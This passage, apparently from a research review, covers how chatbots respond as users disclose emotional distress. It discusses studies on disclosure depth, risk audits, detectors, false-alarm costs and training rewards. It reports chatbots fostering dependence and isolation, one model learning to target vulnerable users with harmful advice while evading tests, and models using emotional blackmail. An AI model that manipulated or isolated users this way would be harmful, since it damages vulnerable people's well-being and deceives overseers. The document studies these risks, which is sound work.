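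For such a person, the realistic alternative to the chatbot may be confiding in no one. But a chatbot that makes loneliness bearable could also weaken the motive to do anything about it. Shi and colleagues fear that people who get used to an AI that is always available will find friends, who are sometimes busy or tired, less worth the effort. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) raises a related concern that teenagers may come to prefer confiding in a chatbot. Much depends on whether the chatbot provides support the person lacked or draws them away from support they had, and neither a depth score nor a reliance label can determine which is happening.

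One of the 12 conversations with harm shows how hard the judgement can be. A woman talked to a chatbot called Lexa about her stepfather, her mother and her own relationship. She told it that she would always love it and be grateful for its help through some of the hardest times in her life, which the researchers cite as an example of attachment, one of their harms. Yet Lexa had encouraged her to talk to other people, and she said this had helped. She also told Lexa that she hated herself and had nothing left to live for, which called for an urgent response whether or not the attachment was good for her.

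## What the chatbot's replies add

One woman told the chatbot Lexa that she had nothing left to live for, and Lexa encouraged her to confide in other people. Another chatbot might have told her that it was all she needed. Any full transcript includes the chatbot's replies, and they are the part of the user's context that developers can most easily change.

### Four replies to one message

Suppose someone sends the message about letting their mother down and gets one of these invented replies:

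- "That sounds painful, especially if you've carried it alone."
- "What makes you think you let her down?"
- "Is there anyone else who knew her that you could tell?"
- "I'm glad you told me. What else have you never told anyone?"

The first reply validates a feeling, which may make the sender feel safe enough to keep thinking about what happened. Agreeing that they let their mother down would also accept their interpretation. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to worry about replies that go along with whatever the user feels or believes. Rumination can intensify distress, and repeated agreement can strengthen a belief even after evidence has disproved it.

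The second reply asks the sender to examine the interpretation. The grieving woman might then remember visiting the hospital every day. But if the challenge comes too soon, it can sound dismissive, and she might drop the subject.

The question in the third reply could lead her to turn to her brother. One person quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* similarly expects that a chatbot "can help with the first step without fear". But the man who has stopped returning his friends' calls might take the same question as a rejection. Chu and colleagues cite research in which replies that relied heavily on referrals made people less motivated to seek help.

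The fourth reply would probably raise the next depth score for both of them. The woman might recall something that puts her guilt in perspective, while the man might gain another reason to write to the chatbot instead of phoning a friend. Nguyen and colleagues describe a gentler way of drawing someone out. A chatbot called Alaric role-played making tea for a user, and the comfortable atmosphere helped her express more of her negative emotions. A depth score would measure the change in what she said, but not whether she felt better afterwards.

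### How chatbots reply to distress

Chu and colleagues studied about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, which Hwang and colleagues had collected from real users. A language model sorted the users' messages into five states, such as distress about an event, internal distress and requests for help. It sorted the chatbots' replies into seven types: pushback or referral, caring, advice, follow-up questions, validation, agreement with a belief, and other. The researchers estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply in each state.

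When users described internal distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give advice than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) or Replika (by 30). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant type of reply, perhaps because its users talk to many different characters. The users and settings also differed, which may explain some of these contrasts.

Over the four weeks in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1, the probability that it answered internal distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The probability of pushback or referral rose by about 4 points a week, but only 8 per cent of that rise was pushback against what the user had said. The rest was mostly limit-setting and referral. Over the same weeks, the participants' disclosures to GPT-4.1 became closer in depth to those they made to their own companions, so it seems to have asked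 fewer follow-up questions as they disclosed more.

A chatbot's question can prompt reflection or start another round of rumination, so asking fewer questions isn't necessarily worse. Chu and colleagues consider follow-up questions the type of reply most likely to keep people working through their feelings, but they did not test whether users who got more of them were better off. Their method also missed about two-thirds of the replies that human coders classed as pushback or referral.

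### The TraDE experiment

In real conversations, depth, length and topic all change together, so it is hard to tell which one a chatbot is responding to. In October 2026, Kwok and colleagues published Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation (TraDE), an experiment that separates them by holding the current disclosure fixed and varying what the user disclosed earlier.

The researchers simulated 42 users by combining six topics, such as career and family, with seven vulnerabilities, such as shame and a fear of abandonment. A language model wrote the users' messages at set levels from D1 (public facts) to D4 (emotional vulnerability). For each sequence of levels, each model tested had three conversations with every user, or 126 conversations in all. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and three open-weight models (Gemma-3-27B-IT, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B).

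The main test compared two pairs of histories. In the first pair, one history climbed from D1 to D4 and the other stayed at D4. In the second, one fell from D4 to D1 and the other stayed at D1. After each history, the model received a matched test message at each of the four levels. The three open models also rated all the replies on 26 behaviours, including empathy, agreement and redirecting the user to other people. This gave 2 pairs × 4 models × 4 test levels × 26 behaviours = 832 comparisons.

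History made a statistically significant difference in 119 of the comparisons (14.3 per cent). Differences were about as common after a D1 test message (14.9 per cent) as after a D4 one (17.3 per cent). They were most common in framing (whether the model accepts the user's account of a situation or questions its assumptions), which changed in 18 of 32 comparisons. Redirection to other people changed in 9 of 32.

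In one example, a user said they were focusing on work and climbing. After the history in which disclosure depth rose, Qwen3-32B called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". After the history that stayed at D4, it called the same explanation a "shield" against what the user was really feeling. Neither reply is clearly better. The first takes the user at their word, while the second draws on what they said earlier but presumes to know their feelings. The count of 119 likewise shows only that replies differed, not which were more helpful.

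Most of the differences were small, with a median of no more than 0.016 across all the behaviours, although the median for framing was about 0.14. The writing model also failed to reach the intended level at least once in nearly half of the climbing and falling conversations, usually at D3. When the researchers excluded every conversation with such a failure, the number of significant differences dropped from 119 to 79, though part of that drop may only reflect the smaller sample.

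Kwok and colleagues then varied particular features of the history:

| What varied | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Deepest level reached (two tests) | 5 of 416 and 8 of 416 |
| Position of the deepest message | 8 of 376 |
| Order of messages, climbing histories | 5 of 416 |
| Order of messages, falling histories | 1 of 416 |
| Average depth, with the peak held fixed | 10 of 1,248 |
| Depth and number of deep messages together | 85 of 416 |

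The last row suggests that accumulated exposure to deep disclosure matters more than its peak or order. But that row compares the history containing the most D4 messages to one that stayed at D1 throughout, a much bigger contrast than in the other rows. The researchers can't say whether depth, duration or recency produced the effect. If order does matter little, knowing whether a user's scores formed a hill or a climb would not help much to predict the chatbot's replies.

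The effects also outlasted the deep disclosure. In another test, users gradually reached D4 and then sent four D1 messages. Right after the D4 message, 38 combinations of model and behaviour differed from a conversation that had stayed at D1. Four messages later, 30 still did, with the differences at a median of 58 per cent of their original size. One user mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user later needed to find a project rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol's advice included what to do "if searching starts another panic attack".

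### When users step back

Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters in an existing collection of emotional support conversations. They looked for stretches in which a help-seeker's disclosure deepened, receded, or deepened and then receded, and compared how the replies changed over each stretch. The table gives the number of models whose pattern of change differed significantly from the humans'.

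| Behaviour | Deepening | Receding | Rising and falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user's framing | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Agreement | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Validation | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

For these behaviours, models differed from people most consistently when users stepped back from deep disclosure. But a second measure of validation, from another benchmark, showed the opposite, with seven models differing from people when users disclosed more deeply and four when users stepped back.

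In one conversation, a human supporter reassured someone who was anxious about failing a test, then asked, "What was your score?" once the conversation became more factual. GPT-4.1 praised a user's tight budget as a smart move early on, but after a D4 disclosure it answered another remark about the budget with emotional reassurance. Someone who had moved on might find this attentive, or might feel pulled back into the distress. We can't tell which from the study, because the researchers didn't ask anyone. The human supporters also may not be a model of good practice, and they were answering real people while the models answered simulated ones.

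TraDE measured the chatbot's replies but did not measure harm. Its simulated users followed a fixed schedule, so they sent a D4 message when one was due, regardless of how the chatbot had replied. The experiment shows that disclosure can change the chatbot's replies, but it was not designed to show whether those replies affect what users disclose.

### Four courses of risk

The simulated users did react to the replies in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in February 2026. The audit combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and insecure attachment, with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or becoming dependent on the chatbot, to create 30 users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. It was instructed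 to stay in character while trying to provoke unsafe replies. It also rated each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental health risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated each whole conversation in the same way.

The researchers' main idea is that an ordinarily supportive reply can reinforce a particular person's problem. Reassurance comforts most people, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may seek it repeatedly. The ratings fit this idea, since the same aim led to much riskier replies for some vulnerabilities than for others.

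A clustering program sorted the conversations into four courses of overall risk:

- Low: the replies caused little concern throughout.
- Gradual: concern built up over several turns.
- Early: concern rose after the first turn and stayed high.
- Recovering: concern rose and then fell.

These groups overlap considerably. On a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, four groups scored .323 and three scored .305. Many conversations also ended before the tenth turn, often because the simulated user had got the unsafe reply it was seeking. The researchers filled the missing turns with the last score, which could make risk seem to stay high when nobody had measured it. When they continued these conversations to ten turns, 83.5 per cent stayed in the same group.

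The four courses describe the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's health. In a "recovering" conversation, the chatbot's replies became safer, but a real user might already have felt worse by then.

The audit also tested the effect of changing one message. The researchers took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 for concern, replaced the first such reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored an average of 0.41 points lower for concern than in the original version. Rewriting the user's previous message more calmly also made the chatbot's next reply safer. The user and the chatbot therefore influenced each other, at least when one of them was simulated.

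Judging a single reply is difficult even for clinicians. Ratings from 27 clinicians correlated only .41 with one another, and the automated scores correlated .49 with the clinicians' ratings. The chatbots were older models, such as GPT-4o and Grok 4, and for most companies, the newer model was safer than the older one.

### Pressure to become a companion

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage parasocial behaviour, which here means treating the chatbot as a person, becoming attached to it or depending on it. Claude Sonnet 4 played four invented adults, including a recently widowed retiree, and in each conversation escalated one of these behaviours, all three or none. Running each combination of adult and behaviour pattern five times with each of eight chatbots produced 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. Two AI judges scored every reply on seven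 signals, from 0 for maintaining a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the behaviour.

When users escalated all three behaviours, the overall scores of six of the eight chatbots rose significantly, by 0.24 to 0.85 points, while those of the two Claude models hardly changed. Average scores across all conversations ranged from 0.139 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.987 for an older, fast version of Grok. Another Grok model told a user who was handing over decisions, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

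Those figures come from the main judge. The second judge ranked the chatbots almost identically but disagreed on 10 of the 24 main comparisons, and in 7 of them it found an effect in the opposite direction. The ranking of chatbots is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences. Under the scoring instructions, ordinary empathy towards a distressed user should count as neutral on the signals of dependency, but the second judge seems to have applied this rule to every signal. No human rated the replies, so the study can't show which judge correctly distinguished comfort from encouragement.

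The simulated user had instructions to keep escalating after pushback and to have no realisations, so a reply that would have prompted a real widower to ring his daughter could not have done so here. CoMPASS can therefore show whether a chatbot resists pressure, but not whether resisting helps the user.

### Risk factors that recur

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) looked for eight risky chatbot behaviours in real conversations, such as claiming emotions, asking users to stay for the chatbot's own sake and presenting itself as better than human company. They trained detectors on 47,062 AI replies, most of which they had labelled automatically. The best system had a precision of .86 and a recall of .76 on replies that a person had labelled.

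They applied it to 6,237 replies from 705 conversations in which users or chatbots showed signs of delusional thinking. It flagged 14.9 per cent of the replies, compared with 1.5 per cent in a sample of general chatbot conversations. To see whether the behaviours recurred, the researchers calculated a lift for each one:

lift = P(behaviour in the next reply, given that it is in this one) ÷ P(behaviour in any reply)

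The lifts ranged from 3.6 for claiming emotions to 7.3 for asking users to stay or return. (One behaviour, encouraging privacy violations, was too rare to estimate.)

A high lift doesn't show that one risky reply leads to another. Suppose a behaviour appears at random in half the replies of one conversation in ten, and never in the others. It would appear in 5 per cent of all replies but in 50 per cent of those that follow an instance of it, which is a lift of 10 even though the behaviour never builds up. The clustering might only mean that some users or some chatbots have more conversations of this kind.

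Role-play also complicates the scoring of a chatbot's replies. In a set of Replika conversations, an AI judge flagged 26.7 per cent of replies as claims to have a physical body, and most of the flagged replies contained stage directions. The judge could flag Alaric's tea in the same way.

Because the detectors need only the chatbot's replies, a company could use them while reading less of what users write. But the detectors can't show whether a user was distressed or accepted what the chatbot offered. Akpinar and colleagues say that a single detection is not evidence of harm, and that only research following users over time could show which patterns predict harm.

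### Scoring both sides

None of these studies tests whether scoring both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies predicts what happens to users better than scoring the user's messages alone, but there are good reasons to expect some improvement. The student who mentioned suicidal thoughts and the man waiting for a biopsy result had the same depth scores, which rose and then fell. The replies show that the chatbot's answer to the student missed the point before she went back to her chemistry homework.

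Replies are less helpful for telling apart the two people who might have sent the message about their mother, because both could get the same reply. If a chatbot invites every user to confide only in it, we can't use that invitation to predict which users will come to harm, even if it contributes to the harm. Replies from the same chatbot also differ largely because users' messages differ, so the user's score already reflects some of the information in the replies.

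What the user writes after the reply may be more informative than the reply itself. If the chatbot asks whether there is anyone else to tell, the woman might answer that she will talk to her brother, and the man that he would rather tell the chatbot. Their disclosures were equally deep, but these answers suggest how willing each is to confide in other people. A system could score the disclosure, the reply and what the user writes next. The simulated studies can't show how well this would work, because TraDE's users followed a schedule and those in the other studies were instructed to push for bad replies.

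### The missing test on real users

Data for a small first test may already exist. Chu and colleagues coded people's conversations with GPT-4.1, and the same people answered weekly questions about attachment and dependence for Hwang and colleagues. Researchers could check whether the chatbot's replies in the first week predict how people's answers changed by the fourth, after accounting for the depth of their disclosures. Only 84 people remained by then, so the test would detect only a strong link, and even that might arise because more troubled users draw different replies.

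Random assignment would deal with that problem. Researchers could compare two acceptable chatbot styles, though they couldn't ethically give people a chatbot that urges them to drop their friends. One chatbot might mainly validate users' feelings, while the other would also ask how they interpreted the situation and who else they had told. The researchers would measure distress, loneliness, dependence and time with other people at the start and for several months afterwards. They would also need to set their scoring method in advance and test its predictions on users whose data they had not used to develop it.

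If the style of reply had an effect as small as that of expressive writing (a d of about 0.15), such a trial would need about 1,400 people, split between two groups, to detect it reliably. It would need about four times as many to detect a difference of that size in the effect between two equally large groups of users, such as isolated and well-supported ones.

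## Using the measures as warnings, evaluations and training rewards

To test a detector of harmful escalation, researchers need to compare its flags with a label, which is an outcome recorded for each user. The label could be lower well-being some months later, a loss of autonomy, clinical danger or the user's own regret. The same conversation can count as harmful under one of these labels but not under another.

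### What the detector should predict

Suppose a woman spends several weeks telling a chatbot about her husband's drinking. The chatbot says he will never change and drafts a message telling him she is leaving. She sends it without changing it and regrets it that night. Six months later she is happier than she has been for years and glad she left.

| Label | Was the conversation harmful? |
|---|---|
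| Well-being six months later | No |
| Loss of autonomy | Yes, because the chatbot made the judgement and wrote the message |
| Clinical danger | No |
| Regret that night | Yes |
| Regret six months later | No |

Labels also conflict in real data. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude, but much less often when they seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Regret would therefore be a poor label for the users who adopted false beliefs, since most of them went on believing what Claude had told them.

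*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation and made them sadder when conversations ended, but had no detectable effect on their mental health or loneliness after the month. Whether the warm chatbot counts as helpful, harmful or neither therefore depends on which of these outcomes is used as the label.

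Later well-being is a good main label for slow harms because it reflects them even if nobody noticed them at the time. However, losing a job or falling ill can affect well-being far more than a chatbot does. The result also depends on when researchers measure it, since the benefits of disclosure can be delayed or temporary.

A loss of autonomy is easier to see in a transcript, and it can reveal a problem even when the user is content. But a rater has to guess what the user's own values are. The woman might say the chatbot helped her do what she had wanted to do for years.

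Clinical danger requires action even if the chatbot did nothing to cause it. Sharma and colleagues, whose study is mainly about autonomy, say that immediate safety should take precedence in an acute crisis. A label for clinical danger would miss a man who has stopped returning his friends' calls but is not in danger.

Using regret as a measure leaves the final judgment to users, but they can't regret what they haven't noticed, and they may change their minds. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the feedback companies use in training, which people give before they know how the chatbot's advice turned out.

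A single label combining crises, well-being, reliance and regret would be hard to interpret. It would be better to detect crises separately and, for slower harms, predict well-being and reliance as two outcomes. Researchers could then ask users about regret more than once, as a check on both.

### How many flags would be right

If a company had flagged every conversation with a reliance behaviour in the taxonomy study by Nguyen and colleagues, at most 12 of the 72 flagged conversations (16.7 per cent) could have contained harm, compared with 10.5 per cent of all 114 conversations. The company would also have flagged at least 60 of the 102 conversations in which the coders saw no harm.

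A better detector might have a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of harmed users, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it leaves 90 per cent of the others alone. The share of its flags that are right (its precision) also depends on prevalence, the share of users who are harmed:

precision = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

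The table applies this to 100,000 users. Its lowest prevalence is about equal to OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent among weekly users.

| Prevalence | Harmed users flagged | Harmed users missed | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 8,400 | 2,100 | 8,950 | 48% |
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 9,900 | 7% |
| 0.15% | 120 | 30 | 9,985 | 1% |

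A detector this accurate would meet Nguyen and colleagues' standard for satisfactory performance at the one-to-four ratio they used in their tests, where 67 per cent of its flags would be right and its F1 would be .73. But at the rate of deference found in the actual chats, only about 5 per cent of its flags would be right.

Prevalence also depends on what researchers label as harm. If they counted only lasting harm, there would be fewer cases to find, and a smaller share of flags would be correct.

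Checking the same people repeatedly produces more false alarms. If the detector checked 30 conversations from each user and its errors were independent, it would flag 96 per cent of unharmed users at least once. In practice, its errors would probably concentrate on certain people, such as those who write most openly about their feelings, so fewer users would get a false alarm but some would get them repeatedly.

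### The cost of each mistake

Whether a flag justifies a response depends on what the response does when the flag is wrong. Let B be the benefit of responding to someone who needs it, F the harm of responding to someone who doesn't, and p the probability that the flag is right. A response is worthwhile on average when:

p × B > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + B)

Suppose the response to a flag is a gentle question that does 100 times as much good for a person in trouble as it does harm to anyone else. The question is worth asking if p is above about 1 per cent, so the detector, whose flags are right 7 per cent of the time, is good enough. If the response is instead to restrict someone's access, and the benefit is only twice the harm, the threshold rises to 33 per cent and the same flag would not justify it.

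A false alarm can do considerable harm. If the grieving woman wrote that she had let her mother down and received a notice about overreliance, she might decide that confiding had been a mistake and never tell her brother. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a false alarm can disrupt a relationship that the user finds supportive. Akpinar and colleagues note that blanket suppression can push users towards less restrictive services and can hide how often the filter is wrong.

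Even good advice can hurt someone. When the chatbot Lexa encouraged one user to see a therapist, the user replied that she couldn't afford one and was starting to hate herself. A company that counted the referral as a success would have missed her distress.

Someone in danger could die if a crisis detector misses them, so it should be set to allow many more false alarms than a detector for dependence that develops slowly. The extra false alarms are easier to justify when the response is mild. Giving someone a crisis number they don't need does little harm, but contacting a teenager's parents could make things worse if she is afraid of them.

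Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated responses, which require stronger evidence as they become more intrusive. They also say that automated detection alone should not justify a high-stakes intervention. The table shows how graduated responses could work, using their suggestions for deference and exclusivity.

| Evidence | Response | Cost if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One deep disclosure | Reply to what the person said, and perhaps ask whether they have told anyone else | Very little |
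| Repeated deference | Ask what the user thinks before giving advice | A slower answer |
| Repeated claims that only the chatbot understands | Encourage the user to consider other support | The user may feel rejected |
| Possible danger | Ask directly about safety, give crisis contacts and alert a trained reviewer | An uncomfortable question and some loss of privacy |
| Danger that a trained person has confirmed | Contact emergency help or someone the user knows | A serious breach of trust |

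An explicit statement of suicidal intent should get a crisis response immediately, even if the user has shown none of the other signs.

A mild response, such as asking the user a question, can also improve the evidence. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, a flag from the imaginary detector is right 7 per cent of the time. If a second check were equally accurate and made independent errors, a flag from both would be right 39 per cent of the time. Another program reading the same transcript would repeat many of the first one's mistakes. The user's answer can add new information, although some people will hide the truth.

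### Comparing models before release

A depth score can help to evaluate chatbots if developers use it to sort conversations instead of grading them. Suppose raters look for harmful replies in 1,000 conversations with each of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow conversations | 900, of which 1% have a harmful reply | 500, of which 1% have a harmful reply |
| Deep conversations | 100, of which 20% have a harmful reply | 500, of which 10% have a harmful reply |
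| All conversations | 2.9% have a harmful reply | 5.5% have a harmful reply |

Model A looks safer overall because few people confide in it, but Model B is twice as safe for those who do. A developer who looked only at the totals would release the wrong model for the grieving woman, and one who treated deep disclosure as a fault would make the same mistake more confidently. Testing both models on the same messages would avoid this problem, but it would not show how each model affects what people disclose.

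The timing of an evaluation matters too. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, 170 people rated chatbots in a questionnaire right after one conversation. They felt more rapport with a chatbot whose invented life story resembled their own, but ratings made that early can't show whether the rapport lasted or did them any good.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warmer chatbots and come to like the colder ones more than they had at first. A company that tested its models for only one day would overestimate how much users would keep enjoying the warmer one.

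### Rewarding or penalising depth

If a developer rewards a chatbot with points equal to the depth of each message it receives, on a scale from 1 to 4, the man who writes one level 4 message every night for 30 days earns it 120 points. The grieving woman, who sends five such messages, tells her brother and stops writing, earns it 20. The chatbot therefore earns less when it helps someone so well that they no longer need it. Training would favour replies such as "What else have you never told anyone?" over replies that encourage the user to talk to another person.

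Researchers have already trained systems with rewards of this general kind. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, built a counselling chatbot for a first session of cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. They trained a controller to choose what the chatbot should try to do next, such as offer support or identify a feeling. Its reward was:

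reward = 0.5 × relevance of the reply + 0.5 × client's disclosure − 0.001 × turns spent on the stage

The disclosure term counts first-person pronouns and mentions of things like family, work and past experiences. It therefore measures the amount of disclosure, not its depth, and "I told my sister I liked my new job" would score high.

GPT-4o-mini played all the clients, and another model estimated their distress. The table compares the system with a plain language model given only a general instruction to act as a supportive counsellor. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

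| Simulated client | Chatbot | Disclosure | Fall in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | DeepSAGE | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Anxious | Plain model | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Depressed | DeepSAGE | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Depressed | Plain model | 0.26 | 0.93 |

With depressed clients, the plain model drew out less than half as much disclosure, yet distress fell further. The difference in distress was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the plain model was better. But even in a simulation, a higher disclosure score doesn't necessarily mean more relief.

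The distress measure can also overstate improvement. It subtracts the client's lowest distress during the session from their distress at the start, so a client who calmed down briefly but finished in despair would still count as improved.

The reward may have had only a small effect. A version that chose its aims at random scored 0.61 for disclosure with anxious clients and 0.59 with depressed ones, so training added 0.04 and 0.02. Most of the advantage over the plain model must have come from the structured session and the choice of aims.

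The controller had no option to refer someone in crisis. When the researchers gave it messages about self-harm or abuse, it kept choosing to identify unhelpful thoughts. They describe a separate safety procedure for severe cases, but say the system is not ready for real users.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, gave an emotional-support chatbot a reward of 1 if a simulated user had fully expressed their negative thoughts and feelings by the end of the conversation, and 0 otherwise. This is safer than rewarding every deep message, because the chatbot can't increase its reward once the user has said everything. But it still gets 0 if the user decides to keep part of the story for a friend.

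The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives better evidence of what might happen with real people, although the researchers did not train their chatbots to seek disclosure. They adjusted the internal activity of one language model to make it warmer or colder. On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to the warmer versions felt about 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information. They also relied on the chatbot 2.7 points more and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Training a chatbot to increase disclosure could therefore make it warmer in ways that increase attachment without improving users' mental health.

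The researchers also assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics. Emotional topics increased comfort with disclosure by 6.7 points and reliance by 8.6, and after four weeks those participants had slightly worse emotional health than the politics group (by 0.06 standard deviations). The emotional-topics group was doing about as well as people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. This suggests that the emotional conversations provided no benefit rather than causing harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

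Penalising depth has the opposite problem. A chatbot could avoid the penalty by changing the subject, answering curtly or sending everyone to a helpline, until people stopped confiding in it. The grieving woman would get no help. Someone with suicidal thoughts might learn not to mention them, which would make the crisis harder to detect. Rewarding moderate depth would not solve this either, because the woman and the man sent the same message.

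However, a chatbot can be less affectionate without putting people off. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's average comfort with disclosure was 68 out of 100, and the warmer versions raised it only slightly. The coldest version may have been too cold. Of the people who chose to say goodbye to it at the end, 15.8 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

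### Training for engagement and approval

A chatbot can learn to exploit people who confide in it even if its reward does not measure disclosure. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Some users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from what they had said about themselves, and encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice.

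Deep disclosures can supply the cues for this kind of targeting, because people who confide often mention what frightens them and whom they depend on. An average over all users could miss the problem. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect it. Adding safety examples to training did little to reduce the behaviour, and filtering out bad conversations sometimes led the model to manipulate people more subtly.

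Sharma and colleagues found that real users also gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. They then tested a preference model, which scores replies according to what people are likely to prefer and can supply the reward in training. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw risky replies from a chatbot. Choosing from more replies made little difference to the share of chosen replies that were risky, so the preference model did not favour risky replies but gave little protection against them.

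Training a chatbot to be warm can also make its replies less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to be warmer and found that the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when a message expressed sadness. If the man wrote that all his friends had abandoned him, such a model might be more likely to agree, even though he had stopped answering their calls.

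*CogManip* (2026) used instructions instead of training to give DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 goals such as prolonging the conversation or increasing the user's dependence. With these goals, the models used more emotional blackmail and encouraged dependence more. More encouragement of dependence is expected, since dependence was one of the goals, but the models used emotional blackmail without being told to.

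Commercial pressure can favour the same behaviour. *Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve users' well-being, argues that ratings of single replies reward immediate comfort and that companies rarely measure what happens later. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that constant validation can sustain the problem that brought someone to the chatbot. Both accounts of the incentives are plausible, but neither shows how much harm the incentives cause.

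### Rewards that leave depth out

One alternative is to reward the quality of a reply at a given depth of disclosure. Raters would compare two replies to the same message, so the chatbot could not increase its reward by getting people to send deeper messages. Raters would have to ignore how much the user disclosed next, or training would again reward the chatbot for drawing out deeper disclosures.

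*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user told the model Qwen 3 32B that they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. As the conversation went on, Qwen encouraged the user's growing isolation, presented itself as their only companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide. When the researchers limited changes in the model's internal activity that moved it away from its usual assistant character, Qwen still offered emotional support but also pointed the user towards other people. A quality reward should favour the second kind of reply without penalising the user's disclosure.

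Reliable ratings would be hard to get because clinicians often disagree about chatbot replies, and raters may mistake warmth for quality. Written criteria would help, but researchers would still have to check whether high-scoring replies left people better off.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning such later effects into training rewards or limits. These are the right outcomes to target, but they provide a very weak training signal. If someone gets 200 replies in a month and then fills in one questionnaire, the result doesn't show which replies helped. Kirk and colleagues needed about 2,000 people to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between two kinds of conversation, and training has to compare far more than two. A chatbot could also improve its average score by driving unhappy users away before they answered.

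Later outcomes are more useful for choosing between finished versions of a chatbot and for testing the criteria for good replies. Developers could then train on reply quality and use the depth score only to decide which conversations to examine. They should keep the score out of training because the chatbot might otherwise learn to change it without changing what happens to users, which would make the score less informative for monitoring.

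### A study that could settle the question

A better study than the existing surveys would follow several thousand users of general assistants and companion apps. It would score their conversations from the first month and use those scores to predict what happened over the next five months.

Participants would answer short questionnaires each week about well-being, loneliness, time with other people and reliance on the chatbot. They would report any regret after one month and after six. Kirk and colleagues have shown that frequent measurement is feasible, since 89 per cent of participants completed their four-week trial. More people would drop out of a longer study, so the researchers would need to contact those who stopped using the chatbot instead of assuming they had recovered.

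The researchers would write down their definition of harm before looking at the results. They would then build a series of models, adding one kind of information at a time:

| Model | Information added |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Well-being, loneliness, reliance and amount of chatbot use at the start |
| Static depth | Average and highest depth |
| Trajectory | Slope, curvature and return to shallower talk |
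| Pace | Speed of deepening, including compared with the user's own history |
| Context | Other people the user confides in, purpose, ability to stop, and the chatbot's replies |

The D1 to D4 rule could supply the static depth scores. Kwok and colleagues put messages without self-disclosure, such as "for sure", in a separate category, D0, and did not score their depth. The study should also leave these messages out of the average, or people who sent many short answers would seem to disclose less deeply.

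The order in which information is added to the models affects how useful each kind appears. If trajectory and context both show that someone is withdrawing from friends, whichever is added first will seem more useful. The researchers should therefore also add each kind to the static score on its own.

Researchers would test every model on people whose data they had not used to build it. Holding back some messages from the same people would not be enough, because a model can learn one person's habits and appear to have learned a general rule. Testing on users of a different app would show whether the results hold there too.

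Suppose the researchers held back data from 1,000 users, of whom 100 came to harm. They could estimate a sensitivity of 80 per cent to within about 8 percentage points. If only 10 came to harm, the margin would be about 25 points, so a study of rare harms would have to be much larger.

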